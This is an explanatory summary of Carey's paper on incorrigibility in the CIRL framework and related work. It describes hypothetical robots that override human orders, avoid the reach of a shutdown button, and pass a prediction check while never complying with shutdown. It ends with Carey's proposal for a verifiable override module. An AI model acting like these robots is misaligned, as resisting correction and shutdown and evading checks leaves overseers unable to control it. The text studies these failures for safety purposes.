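*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove a robot's reason to obey. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person fully knows. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do.

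In 10% of cases the robot has a sign error and thinks the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the robot always takes the risky action. It expects people to slip occasionally, and the order to choose the safe action looks like a slip whichever value θ has. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. Even with the best possible results in all the other cases, the average is −1.05.

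Adding a shutdown button doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot expects to lose value by shutting down. If the designer programs the robot to obey every shutdown order, the person can always order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it has a reason to do so, and the average becomes negative again.

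Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, its behaviour depends on trivial details, such as whether it gains or loses slightly by avoiding the button.

He also found a case that the check proposed by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming error makes the robot treat them as the same action. The robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes the check, then carries out the bad action whenever it tries to copy her. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could pass every test of its predictions and never shut down.

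These are constructed examples, and Carey chose the payoffs to make disobedience harmful. They show that a robot's uncertainty about θ doesn't guarantee that it will accept correction, but they don't show how often real errors would have this effect. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, similarly concludes that robots can resist correction after small changes to the assumptions that the game happens once, that the person is rational and that she loses nothing by giving feedback.

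A robot can also disobey because it is too uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a person's action can leave a robot uncertain about the true goal, however reliable the person is, if that action is also a best action under another goal. For example, after Milli and Dragan's literal robot sees someone keep to the pavement, it still assigns a probability of one third to grass being allowed. If crossing the grass gains 10 when it is allowed and loses 3 when it isn't, the robot expects to gain about 1.3 by crossing, and making it less confident would not make it more obedient.

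Carey therefore argues for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the robot's inferences. He proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the robot even if the robot's prior, reward function and list of actions are all wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but leaves open how to create the right incentive.
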